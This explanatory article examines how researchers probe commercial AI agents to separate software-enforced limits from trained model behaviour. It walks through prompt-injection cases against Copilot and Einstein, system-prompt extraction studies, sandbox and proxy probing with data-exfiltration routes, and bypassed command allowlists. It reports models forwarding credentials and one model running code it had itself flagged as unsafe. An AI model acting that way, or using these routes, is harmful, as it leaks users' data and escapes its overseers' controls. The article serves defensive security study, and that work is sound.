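# Reverse engineering commercial AI agents to find their hard security boundaries

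## What makes a security boundary hard

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. ChatGPT can operate a web browser, Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's mail and documents, and Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Ordinary software enforces some of the limits on what these agents do with that access, and an agent cannot cross those limits however the model behaves. Other limits depend on how the vendor trained or instructed the model, and the agent usually keeps to them. Vendors seldom publish the full design of their agents, so outsiders have to tell the two kinds of limit apart by studying the product itself, which engineers call reverse engineering.

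### The path of one request

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file.

The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request with the vendor's standing instructions (the system instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the earlier conversation. The model processes this text and produces more text. If the task needs the mailbox, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool, such as mail search, and fills in its parameters, such as a keyword and a range of dates. The mailbox is not searched until the harness runs the tool call. The harness then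 adds the results, which include other people's emails, to the text, and the model processes all of it again. The next tool call might open a message or write a file. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a tool call, and the client, the part of the product on the user's own machine, displays the answer.

Software can impose limits at many points on this path. The harness can leave a tool off the list and reject any call that names it. It can also check a call's parameters, for example to reject a file path outside a chosen folder, or hold the call until the user approves it. The mail server can reject a search that the user's account isn't permitted to make. If the tool runs code, the operating system can confine that code to a sandbox, where it can reach only the files, network and system functions allowed to it. Egress control, which limits the network destinations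 the code can contact, can stop data from leaving. The harness can also withhold part of a tool's result from the model, and the client can block an image or a link in the final answer from loading.

A checkpoint outside the main model may not be a hard boundary if it depends on another model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that two of the company's agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, send tool calls through proxies, which are programs that relay traffic and check it on the way. The proxies enforce rules about files and network destinations. They can also inspect what a tool returns before the main model processes it, and can use a small, fast AI model to do so. The file and network rules hold however any model interprets the text, but the small model's inspection can fail if it misjudges what it reads.

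### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

The emails and web pages that enter the loop come from people other than the user, some of whom may be hostile. Prompt injection is text in such content that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report released with that model, gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages to be sent to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent processes the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker needs no particular victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. In a 2025 conference talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group gave a simpler example of an assistant with tools for checking the weather and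 buying products. The weather service replies that it is sunny and adds a request to buy its book a hundred times.

The weakness arises because the model receives all its input as one sequence of text. The harness can label the parts, and vendors train their models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are more text in the same sequence, and training gives the model only a tendency to follow them. A conventional processor, by contrast, can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run its contents as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building on a version of that marking that worked only with some probability. An agent's designers are in roughly that position whenever they rely on the model to ignore an instruction in a document.

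A vendor also couldn't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in the content it processes, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that is supposed to change what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise one issue in a software project, finds on the page that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. The user would probably be pleased. According to them, this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about an instruction's source.

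Attackers also now write messages that don't look like attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a routine office message about a restructuring, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, it worked against ChatGPT half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI compares such messages to social engineering of people, and says that filters that classify inputs as malicious or harmless usually miss them. To catch one, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts needed to expose it.

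### Hard and soft boundaries

Michael Bargury named the two kinds of limit in a 2025 essay for Zenity Labs, *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*. He calls a limit hard if software enforces it and soft if it depends on how an AI model behaves. Training and system instructions are soft boundaries, and so is a separate AI classifier that screens documents for hidden instructions. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in claiming that the model vendors' own safeguards fall short. But Anthropic's engineers make much the same distinction between what a model tends to do and what its environment lets it reach.

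Bargury draws a comparison with database injection, a common attack on websites from the 1990s onward. A vulnerable website builds a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types into a form. If the text includes characters that have a meaning in the command language, the database may run part of it as a command. Programmers addressed this systematically by treating the visitor's text as a source, the database query as a sink, and the function that neutralises special characters as a sanitizer. A program can then search the website's code for any route from source to sink that bypasses the sanitizer. Standard libraries now neutralise the characters by default. Bargury considers the technical problem solved, although organisations still make the mistake.

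No one can reliably trace how data flows through a language model. A log can show that the agent fetched a document and then searched the web, but not whether words from the document ended up in the search query or whether the document caused the search. An AI filter that strips instructions out of documents acts as a sanitizer, but it is statistical and misses some. The parts of an agent around the model are ordinary software, where established methods of tracing data still work. To keep documents from ever triggering a web search, a designer can withhold the search tool from the part of the agent that reads them.

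Hard boundaries can also fail, either because a bug stops the software from enforcing its rule or because the rule is incomplete. Anthropic reports both kinds of failure. Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project, and Claude Cowork let data out through an approved address because the rule did not restrict whose account could receive it. In each case the engineers could identify the faulty assumption and change the code, and the fix then held against every wording of the attack. Retraining a model after a successful injection only makes that attack and similar ones less likely to succeed. In Bargury's view, some attack will always get past a soft boundary, and when one does, the system is working as designed.

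A hard boundary makes an agent less useful. Bargury compares imposing one to removing a whole organ as a precaution, and he observed in 2025 that market pressure was leading vendors to drop such restrictions one after another. Setting a hard boundary also requires knowing the environment in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody knows this until the user has typed the request. Something then has to turn the request into a rule, and the obvious candidate is another language model. Browser agents are harder still to restrict because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks captures very little about their effects.

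Unlike hard boundaries, soft boundaries apply on websites that no engineer has catalogued, and they can take account of meaning. A hard rule that lets an agent email colleagues also lets it send them the wrong email, and only something that can interpret the message might notice the mistake.

### How often injection succeeds

Soft boundaries have also improved a lot. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was tested by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests in attacking AI models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The two tests may not be the same, so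 the size of the improvement is uncertain. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses another Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, and reports success rates of 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company on that benchmark.

The long-run risk can be calculated from the single-attempt success rate if every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The table compares this calculation with the measured rates.

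| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test, 2025 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5 to 6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Indirect Prompt Injection, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

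Rounding could explain the gaps in the rows for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1. A true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give just over 5% after 100 attempts. Rounding cannot fully explain the small gap for Opus 5, where even a true rate of 0.35% would give 5.1% after 15 attempts, and it falls far short of explaining the gap between 63% and 99.2% for Opus 4.5. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. An attack that has failed nine times against a well-defended task will probably fail the tenth time.

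Another test in the Anthropic system card shows the clustering directly. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. These successes occurred in 7 of the 40 scenarios, but about 18 scenarios would have had at least one if the successes had been spread at random.

Dependence can also help the attacker, since one who learns from failures does better with each attempt. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of the same attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and not a forecast, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack, and repeated attempts raise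 the chance of detection. That is reasonable, but it also means that a figure like 0.1% depends on the attacks used as well as the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the figure for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July 2026. By September it was 4.8%, after Gray Swan's benchmark had gained new scenarios and attacks and Anthropic had changed the test conditions.

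### Whether training can be enough

Bargury suggested, half in jest, that the general intelligence AI laboratories are building could learn to enforce a soft boundary strictly. The case for that optimism is stronger now than when he wrote. OpenAI likewise expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it adds that such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, injections succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against the model without added safeguards. With two safeguards added, one to screen incoming content and one to block risky actions, none succeeded across 110 scenarios. Both safeguards are AI classifiers, so this result came from soft boundaries alone. However, testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7.

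The results from the stronger Gray Swan attacker are harder to interpret because a safety classifier diverted roughly 64% of requests to an older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, but the older model's failures brought the overall attack success rate to 56.87%. The diverted requests may well have been the more dangerous ones, in which case Fable 5.1's results overstate its resistance to injection. Progress is uneven in other ways too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 finds that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but refused openly malicious requests least often of the models compared.

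Christodorescu and colleagues object in principle that a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time still lets an attacker search for the other 1%. No one can prove that a model will always apply a policy, whereas engineers can prove such things about some conventional software. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. How much the remaining failures matter depends on who is attacking. At an average success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who emails a thousand inboxes captures one agent on average. Because the attempts are not independent, most such mailings would capture none, and an occasional one would capture many.

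An exercise inside Anthropic gives a stronger reason not to rely on training. In February 2026, a researcher used email to trick a colleague into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the contents of a credentials file to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Better resistance to injected content would not have changed the result, because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is meant to obey. A classifier also had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped Claude, by blocking the outgoing traffic or access to the file.

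OpenAI reaches a similar position using an analogy to customer service. A company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so it trains the staff and also sets a limit in its computer system on the refunds they can give. Both companies train their own models and have every reason to think well of that training, but neither proposes to rely on it alone.

A hard boundary and a model's trained restraint can look the same from outside. When an agent fails to upload a file, the model may never have produced the tool call, the harness may have rejected it, or the network may have dropped the connection, and the user may see the same apology each time. New phrasing or a model update could undo the model's restraint, while the other two limits would hold until someone found a flaw in the software. So for every limit in the products examined here, we need to establish whether the agent is unable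 to exceed it or just doesn't.

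## How outsiders examine an agent product

An outsider who wants to know why an agent failed to upload a file can examine only what the vendor exposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs without inspecting its internals, and notes that most third-party evaluators have only this. An agent's outputs include its effects on the world, such as a new file or a request that reaches the tester's own server. White-box analysis means reading the product's code. Many agents permit some of both, because the vendor keeps the model and often the harness on its own servers but has to give users the client.

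### Asking the agent about itself

The easiest method is to ask the agent what tools and instructions it has. Both are part of the text that the model processes, so it can often repeat them. The answer gives the tester a list of things to check, but it may be wrong. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Alex Plaskett, NCC Group, 2026) warns that models sometimes list tools that do not exist, and it treats the harness's code as the authority.

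In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) tested this method on 41 commercial models. They had an automated agent try to extract each model's system instructions through an ordinary chat interface, and they report success with all 41. For most models they had no true text to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts, and attempts of different kinds, produced similar text. Only Grok, xAI's model, gave its instructions word for word. Another 29% of the models gave a detailed paraphrase, and 68% gave little beyond an identity and some general guidelines.

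Repeated attempts can agree on a wrong answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one however the question was phrased. This probably happened because their training data included text from other companies' models. A model trained on such text gives the same wrong answer every time, so it passes a consistency test.

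Among the extractions the researchers could check, some were more accurate than others. xAI publishes Grok's instructions, and the extracted version scored 0.89 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. For one of the helper agents inside Claude Code, the extracted text scored 0.94 against text that other people had unpacked from the client. For OpenAI's Codex command-line program, whose instructions are also public, the score was 0.67.

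Even a perfect copy of an agent's instructions would not show whether a hard boundary enforces them. For example, the Claude Code helper's instructions strictly prohibit it from creating, modifying or deleting files. That instruction by itself is a soft boundary. To find out whether there is also a hard one, a tester has to check whether the harness withholds the tools for writing files.

*Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), from the security firm SpecterOps, shows how much a model's description of itself can mislead a careful person. In the summer of 2025, Max Andreacchi, a consultant at the firm, asked Claude about its own design. He inferred an undocumented "dual-Claude" architecture, in which the Claude he was talking to could consult a second one that users could not reach. He knew that the model might be making this up, so he repeated the questions in separate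 conversations and had Claude run code to confirm that something else was answering. The code did call a real function, but Anthropic had announced that function in June 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison reported at the time in *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (2025). It lets small web apps built inside Claude send prompts to the model. A fresh copy of the model with no memory and no tools, answering one prompt at a time, would account for most of what Andreacchi saw. Most of the rest of the architecture came from Claude's own answers, and repeating the questions in new conversations could not correct those answers because the same model was responding each time.

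Researchers can use a model's claim about itself once they have confirmed it with a source other than the model, such as the recorded output of a command, a file in the client, a captured network request or the vendor's documentation.

### Running commands in the code environment of claude.ai

Many agents can run code, so a tester can ask them to run harmless commands that print the operating system's version, list the running processes or fetch a public web page. This requires no attack because these agents are designed to run code. The tester should read the output displayed in the interface rather than the model's summary, which may misreport it.

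In September 2025, Anthropic gave its chat product, claude.ai, the ability to run code on Anthropic's servers. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, Willison (2025) asked Claude to describe this environment and checked each item against the displayed output. The system was Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux from 2024, but its reported kernel version was 4.4.0, which dates from 2016. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs send it requests, known as system calls, to open files or network connections.

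That odd pairing suggests gVisor, an open-source sandbox. gVisor imitates Linux 4.4, which explains the number Willison saw. In an ordinary container, programs have their own view of files and processes but share the host machine's kernel, which handles their system calls. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. gVisor gives each sandbox a substitute kernel, the Sentry, which handles system calls itself instead of passing them to the host. If a program needs a file from outside the sandbox, a separate process fetches it. The Sentry has to make some system calls to the host, but the program inside cannot control them directly, and further rules restrict what the Sentry may do. To escape, a program would therefore normally have to defeat the Sentry before it could attack the host. gVisor makes system calls slower, and some software does not run in it.

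A kernel that old would print the same number, so the version is only a clue. The kernel's startup log is a better clue, because under gVisor it begins with gVisor's name, followed by joke messages. gVisor's *Docker Quick Start* recommends reading the log to confirm that gVisor is running, but warns that an attacker could easily fake it and that no program should rely on it for security. In *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*, cw00h (2025) found log lines naming gVisor in a sibling product, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on the company's servers.

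The list of running processes can also hint at what a container is for. On an ordinary Linux machine, the first process is a general startup program that launches many services. In Claude Code on the web, it was a program named process_api, which cw00h guessed limits memory use and starts commands for the agent. A special-purpose first process suggests a container built for one job, but doesn't show how well the container is isolated. The system's hardware description also named Google Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines, so cw00h inferred that gVisor was running on a virtual machine.

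Willison then tested the network by having Claude try to fetch pages from two test sites and from Google. Each attempt returned a "forbidden" error, and one reply included the name of Envoy, a widely used proxy program. But Claude successfully installed a Python package from the internet when he asked, so the network was evidently up and something was blocking certain destinations. The model had made every request, so its training could not explain the refusals. The environment's settings included a proxy's address, and Willison later noticed that Anthropic's help page listed the permitted destinations: some Anthropic services, GitHub, and the main package libraries for Python and JavaScript. These observations are good evidence of a hard boundary.

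They are weaker evidence that data cannot get out. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, and that lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server that answers it. simedw (2026), in *proxy agents*, describes closing this route separately from web requests when building a sandbox, and a tester has to check it separately too. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports that in another Anthropic sandbox, with the proxy settings removed, direct name lookups failed and a firewall blocked direct connections. It also reports that the allowed list included six destinations that Anthropic had selected and the customer had not added.

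An agent can also act outside its container's limits. Claude's tools for searching the web and fetching pages ran outside the container, where its proxy could not restrict them. Willison suspected that allowing access to GitHub, where anyone can open an account, left many ways to send data out.

In May 2026, Anthropic confirmed outsiders' main inference, that claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on isolated infrastructure with a filesystem that lasts for one session. But before launch, Anthropic's engineers spent most of their effort on parts that harmless commands barely touch, such as authentication between internal services. They considered gVisor well tested already and concentrated on reviewing the newer pieces they had built around it.

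Such findings also go out of date. In August 2026, Claude Code on the web ran on kernel 6.18.5 inside Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, according to notes by Claude reproduced in *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (Willison, 2026). Ten months earlier, cw00h had found gVisor there. Anthropic may have changed the design or may run several at once. Either way, a result for one product in one month cannot be assumed to hold for another product or month.

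### Unpacking the client, watching its traffic and reading source

The client is on the tester's own machine, so the tester can take it apart. Desktop apps and command-line agents often consist largely of JavaScript in an archive, which is readable once extracted, though tedious to work through. Compiled machine code is harder to analyse, but AI models now do much of this work. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) notes that in April 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model as highly capable at analysing compiled programs stripped of their original names.

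Before reading any code, a tester can check which privileged abilities a Mac app declares. xenon-2 found that Anthropic's desktop app declares the right to run virtual machines, which shows that the app can start one but not which tasks run inside it. The unpacked code can show that where the client itself enforces the rules. Plaskett, for example, obtained and published the full set of rules that Claude Code gives to the macOS sandbox. Unpacking does not reveal rules on the vendor's servers, so unpacking Perplexity's Comet browser exposes only the part of its agent that runs in the browser.

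To watch traffic, the tester routes the client's connections through a proxy on the same machine and installs a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt them, or points the client at a local server that records what it receives. If the harness runs on the user's machine, it has to send the model its full input, so the tester can read the system instructions and tool descriptions without asking the model for them. If the harness runs on the vendor's servers, the tester sees only what passes between server and client. This traffic can still be informative, as it was in an analysis of how ChatGPT handles web addresses.

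For *I Reverse-Engineered Claude Code. Here's What Anthropic Isn't Telling You*, the blogger vijaychauhanseo ran Claude Code in isolation with a fake account key and captured its traffic on a local server. The post gives a confidence level for each of its 24 findings, which more such work should do. But an AI agent carried out the audit in a loop, so any single finding is worth checking before relying on it.

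Some vendors publish their source code. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source of eleven coding agents and finds operating-system sandboxes in some and only permission rules in others. Names in the code can mislead. In OpenCode, "sandbox" refers to a separate working copy of a project, and nothing confines the agent to it. Anthropic once released Claude Code's source by accident. According to the newsletter article *Inside Claude Code*, readers found more than 40 tools, each with its own permission check, as well as features that Anthropic had not launched. Code can also be present in a product but switched off. Claude Code contains a sandbox, but Plaskett found that the command-line version leaves it off by default.

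### Controlled tests

To find out whether an agent can send data to an unapproved website, a tester can ask it to send an invented code word, in place of private data, to a server the tester owns. The tester first approves the destination and checks that the code word arrives, since otherwise later failures could come from a broken set-up. The tester then removes the approval, changes nothing else, and checks the server's log to see what arrived. Further runs change the wording of the request. A soft boundary tends to block some wordings and allow others, while a hard one usually produces the same error each time. Experiments on AI browsers have used this kind of comparison to find out which websites' data an agent can reach.

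A consistent refusal can still mislead an outsider about how well an agent is confined. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research describe two tests they ran in 2025 on proprietary agents, which they do not name. One agent diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub and proposed fixes. Its software accepted only commands from an allowlist, so an outsider who tried a forbidden command would have been firmly refused. But some permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so the allowlist did not confine the agent. The agent's container was also poorly isolated and could reach stored copies of other customers' code. The testers had the agent's source code, which sped up the work. They believe a determined outsider could have inferred much the same, partly because the agent posted detailed comments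 even when an attack failed.

The other product was a platform on which customers built their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging page that ran customers' code without involving the model. Code run there could contact any address on the internet, which showed that the model's caution had been the only restraint. The testers also found data left over from earlier containers, which a single testing session could have missed.

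### What it means never to see a success

One success proves that a limit can fail, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it holds. For a soft boundary, a tester can calculate how strong that evidence is. If attempts are again treated as independent, each with success rate *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest success rate consistent with *n* straight failures at 95% confidence. For 25 attempts, it is 11.3%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would see 25 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

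| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so it never reaches zero, however many attempts fail. The last column shows how easily a tester can miss an attack that rarely succeeds. At its rate of 0.1%, which is about what the best models reach on some injection benchmarks, roughly three in four testers would see no successes in 300 attempts.

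The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of what an attacker would do, but an attacker who learns from failures doesn't choose attempts at random. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using system instructions they already knew. Repeating a plain request produced text with a similarity of about 0.80 to the true instructions, whether they allowed 3, 5 or 10 attempts. With an agent that chose each approach based on earlier results, similarity rose from 0.76 at 3 attempts to 0.87 at 5 and 0.89 at 10. Three hundred failures of one kind of attack therefore put an upper bound only on that kind's success rate.

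The number of attempts matters even less for a hard boundary. A proxy that rejects a request to a destination once will presumably reject it every time, so the tester learns nothing from repeating it after the first few tries. The more useful measure is how many different routes the tester has tried. The IBM team got past the allowlist by finding permitted commands that did more than the allowlist's developers had realised, and repeating a forbidden command would never have revealed them.

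### Which limits a vendor will defend

When a test shows that an agent can do something alarming, the vendor may reply that the product is working as intended. Plaskett ran into this with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a coding agent from Anysphere. He writes that before his research, it was hard to tell which attacks were possible "by design" and which violated a boundary that the vendor would fix. These agents are all designed to run commands on the user's computer, so a command that does damage is not in itself a flaw.

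He worked out the answer largely from what vendors had already fixed. The command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor ask users whether they trust an unfamiliar project when they open it. If a script in the project runs before the user answers, the vendor treats this as a vulnerability. If the user accepts and the project's settings then launch the same script, the user is responsible. Cursor's desktop version doesn't ask by default and treats the project as trusted, so the same event could breach a boundary in one Cursor product and be normal behaviour in another.

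Inside a trusted project, most published fixes address sandbox escapes, actions that skipped a required approval, changes to the agent's own protected settings, or connections to unapproved hosts. Plaskett lists nine fixes in Claude Code for skipped approvals alone. A fix or a reward is strong evidence that the vendor accepts a limit as its responsibility. Willison reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw and paid $5,000 after the security firm Parameter Labs found that code in ChatGPT's web page previews could break out and reach users' private data.

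A vendor's reply can also show that a supposed safeguard was never meant to stop much. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant told the IBM team that a user who tags an issue for the agent is consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues object that users can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see, and an issue can contain text that the agent processes but the web page does not display.

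Developers often publish no documentation that would answer such questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. Of its 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety topics. Developers documented a sandbox or virtual machine for only nine agents, and 23 of the 30 products were entirely closed source. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and four companies replied with substantive comments.

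A product may have a safeguard even if its entry in the index is empty. The index distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed "none". Its compilers did not test how the agents behaved, so its figures describe what vendors disclose, and the products may be better or worse protected than the figures suggest. Even when a rule is documented, the documentation may not explain what enforces it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examines five commercial agents among other systems, includes a category for rules that have no known enforcement mechanism and depend entirely on the agent's compliance.

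### Legal limits and disclosure

Terms of use often restrict this work. *Cheap Reverse Engineering* gives the example of Adobe, whose terms have a section against reverse engineering that people who used AI to clone its software seem to have ignored. How far such terms bind a security researcher varies by country. Permission to run code in a product's container also doesn't include permission to attack the host machine or look for other customers' files. Careful testers use only their own accounts and invented data.

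Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a programme for receiving reports of flaws, in some cases with payment. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately, as the IBM team did, and hold back the details until there is a fix. Much of the public evidence about agents' boundaries therefore concerns versions that vendors have since changed.

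## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Einstein: cutting the path from data to action

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's emails, files, calendars and chat messages, and Salesforce Einstein does much the same for customer records. Both products handle text written by strangers, because anyone can email an employee or submit a support request. Each vendor removed one step on the path from such text to a harmful action, and outside researchers found ways around both restrictions.

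### How Copilot retrieves documents

A language model has no built-in information about a company's private documents, so Copilot searches for relevant ones before the model answers. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System* explains that software searches an index for documents related in meaning to the user's question. It adds what it finds to the question and the system instructions, and the model processes them together. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. With it, an employee who asks about holiday allowance can get an answer based on the company's own policy.

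To learn how Copilot arranges this text, Zenity's researcher tried to make the model repeat it. Most of the answers were close to random. After dozens of attempts, one answer correctly gave a file's type and the time it was last modified. The model was unlikely to have guessed the time. Answers to further questions suggested that Copilot puts a few facts about each file before an extract from it, with a keyword marking where the extract begins.

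Such markers cannot force the model to treat the extract as data. Microsoft (2025) describes a more elaborate defence against prompt injection, which can insert a special character between all the words of an outside document. Microsoft calls even this defence "probabilistic", which is close to what Bargury calls soft, and it calls hard boundaries "deterministic".

### Could a retrieved email start a new tool call?

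Bargury's team examined this question in Copilot for the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If a retrieved email could affect only the wording of an answer, an attacker could mislead the user but not direct Copilot's tools.

The team identified ten security mechanisms in the product. Some probably depended on the model's behaviour, such as deflecting suspicious questions. Others restricted what Copilot could reach. It could search the web through Bing and use the results, but it could not open the websites themselves. The slides for *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) also list "No URLs or images" among the mechanisms. At first, these limits kept the researchers from getting data out of the company, even when they assumed control of an employee's account.

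Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) reports that, after long effort, the team got text in a retrieved message to make Copilot call tools. In one demonstration, a user asked how to reach an administration page, and the injected text made Copilot run an unrequested web search and present the attackers' site as the answer. The team also leaked private data through web searches, even though these were restricted to Bing. None of the ten security mechanisms prevented the attack. The team praises Microsoft's security staff for their cooperation but criticises the company for giving customers so little means of monitoring Copilot that other security firms have to reverse engineer it.

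Bargury later argued that Microsoft could have assigned retrieval to an agent that cannot start a web search. A model has to process the documents to answer questions about them, but that model would have no other tools. An instruction hidden in an email could then change only the answer.

This would make Copilot less useful. Suppose an employee asks it to check the news about the supplier named in a contract. The search needs a name that appears only in the contract, so a component that cannot search would have to stop and give the name to the user. If it automatically passed the name to a more powerful component, it would reopen a small path from the document to the tools. In 2025, Microsoft presented FIDES, a research system that aims to control such paths by tracking where information came from.

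The design would also fail to stop some attacks. Bargury's team showed that a planted email could make Copilot give the wrong bank details for a supplier, an attack that requires no new tool call.

Salesforce and Microsoft cut the path in other places:

| Design | Path of a stranger's text | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot as tested in 2024 | email → retrieval → model → new tool call | none |
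| Bargury's alternative | email → retrieval → model without other tools → answer | model to new tool call |
| Einstein's record search | support request → database search → fixed display | search result to model |
| Copilot's image restriction | email → retrieval → model → answer containing an image link | image link to outside server |

### Einstein's unread records

Einstein works inside Salesforce's customer database. Zenity Labs' *Inside Salesforce Einstein* describes how a supervising agent passes each request to a specialised sub-agent, which then chooses tools. One built-in tool, Query Records, turns the request into a database query. Einstein displayed the resulting records directly in a fixed component of the interface, whereas most agents pass such results to the model. An instruction hidden in a customer's message would therefore appear on screen as ordinary text, and no model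 would act on it.

This protection made Einstein less useful, since it could list users' open cases but did not interpret the list for them. A separate tool summarised individual records using its own model. This design resembles Bargury's alternative, provided the summarising model had no tools.

Zenity inferred the restriction partly from what Einstein displayed, which was visibly the database's own output. This showed that no model had rewritten the records before they appeared, but a model could still receive them later. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* reports that Einstein could answer follow-up questions about a list it had just displayed. The researchers put a harmless invented fact in one record, and Einstein later repeated it as true. The search results had stayed in the conversation, and the model processed them on the next turn.

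Salesforce's design therefore depended on records kept from the model during one turn staying out of its later decisions. The display did not help users notice an attack, because it showed only the first three records while the rest still entered the conversation. How much damage an attacker could do depended on the customer's settings. By default, Einstein had no tools for changing records, but administrators could easily add them. With one such tool enabled, the researchers made Einstein replace the email addresses of a company's contacts after an employee asked two ordinary questions. They had delivered the instructions through a public support form, and found hundreds of such forms online.

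Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, declined to give a date, and closed the report. *Prompt Mines* ends by stating that the attack still worked, but The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce told the news site SecurityWeek it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025. Zenity may have written its statement before that date, or the fix may have covered less than the researchers' full method. Salesforce's reported statement does not explain the fix, which could have been a hard boundary, such as removing old search results from the conversation, or a filter for suspicious text.

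### Copilot's image restriction and EchoLeak

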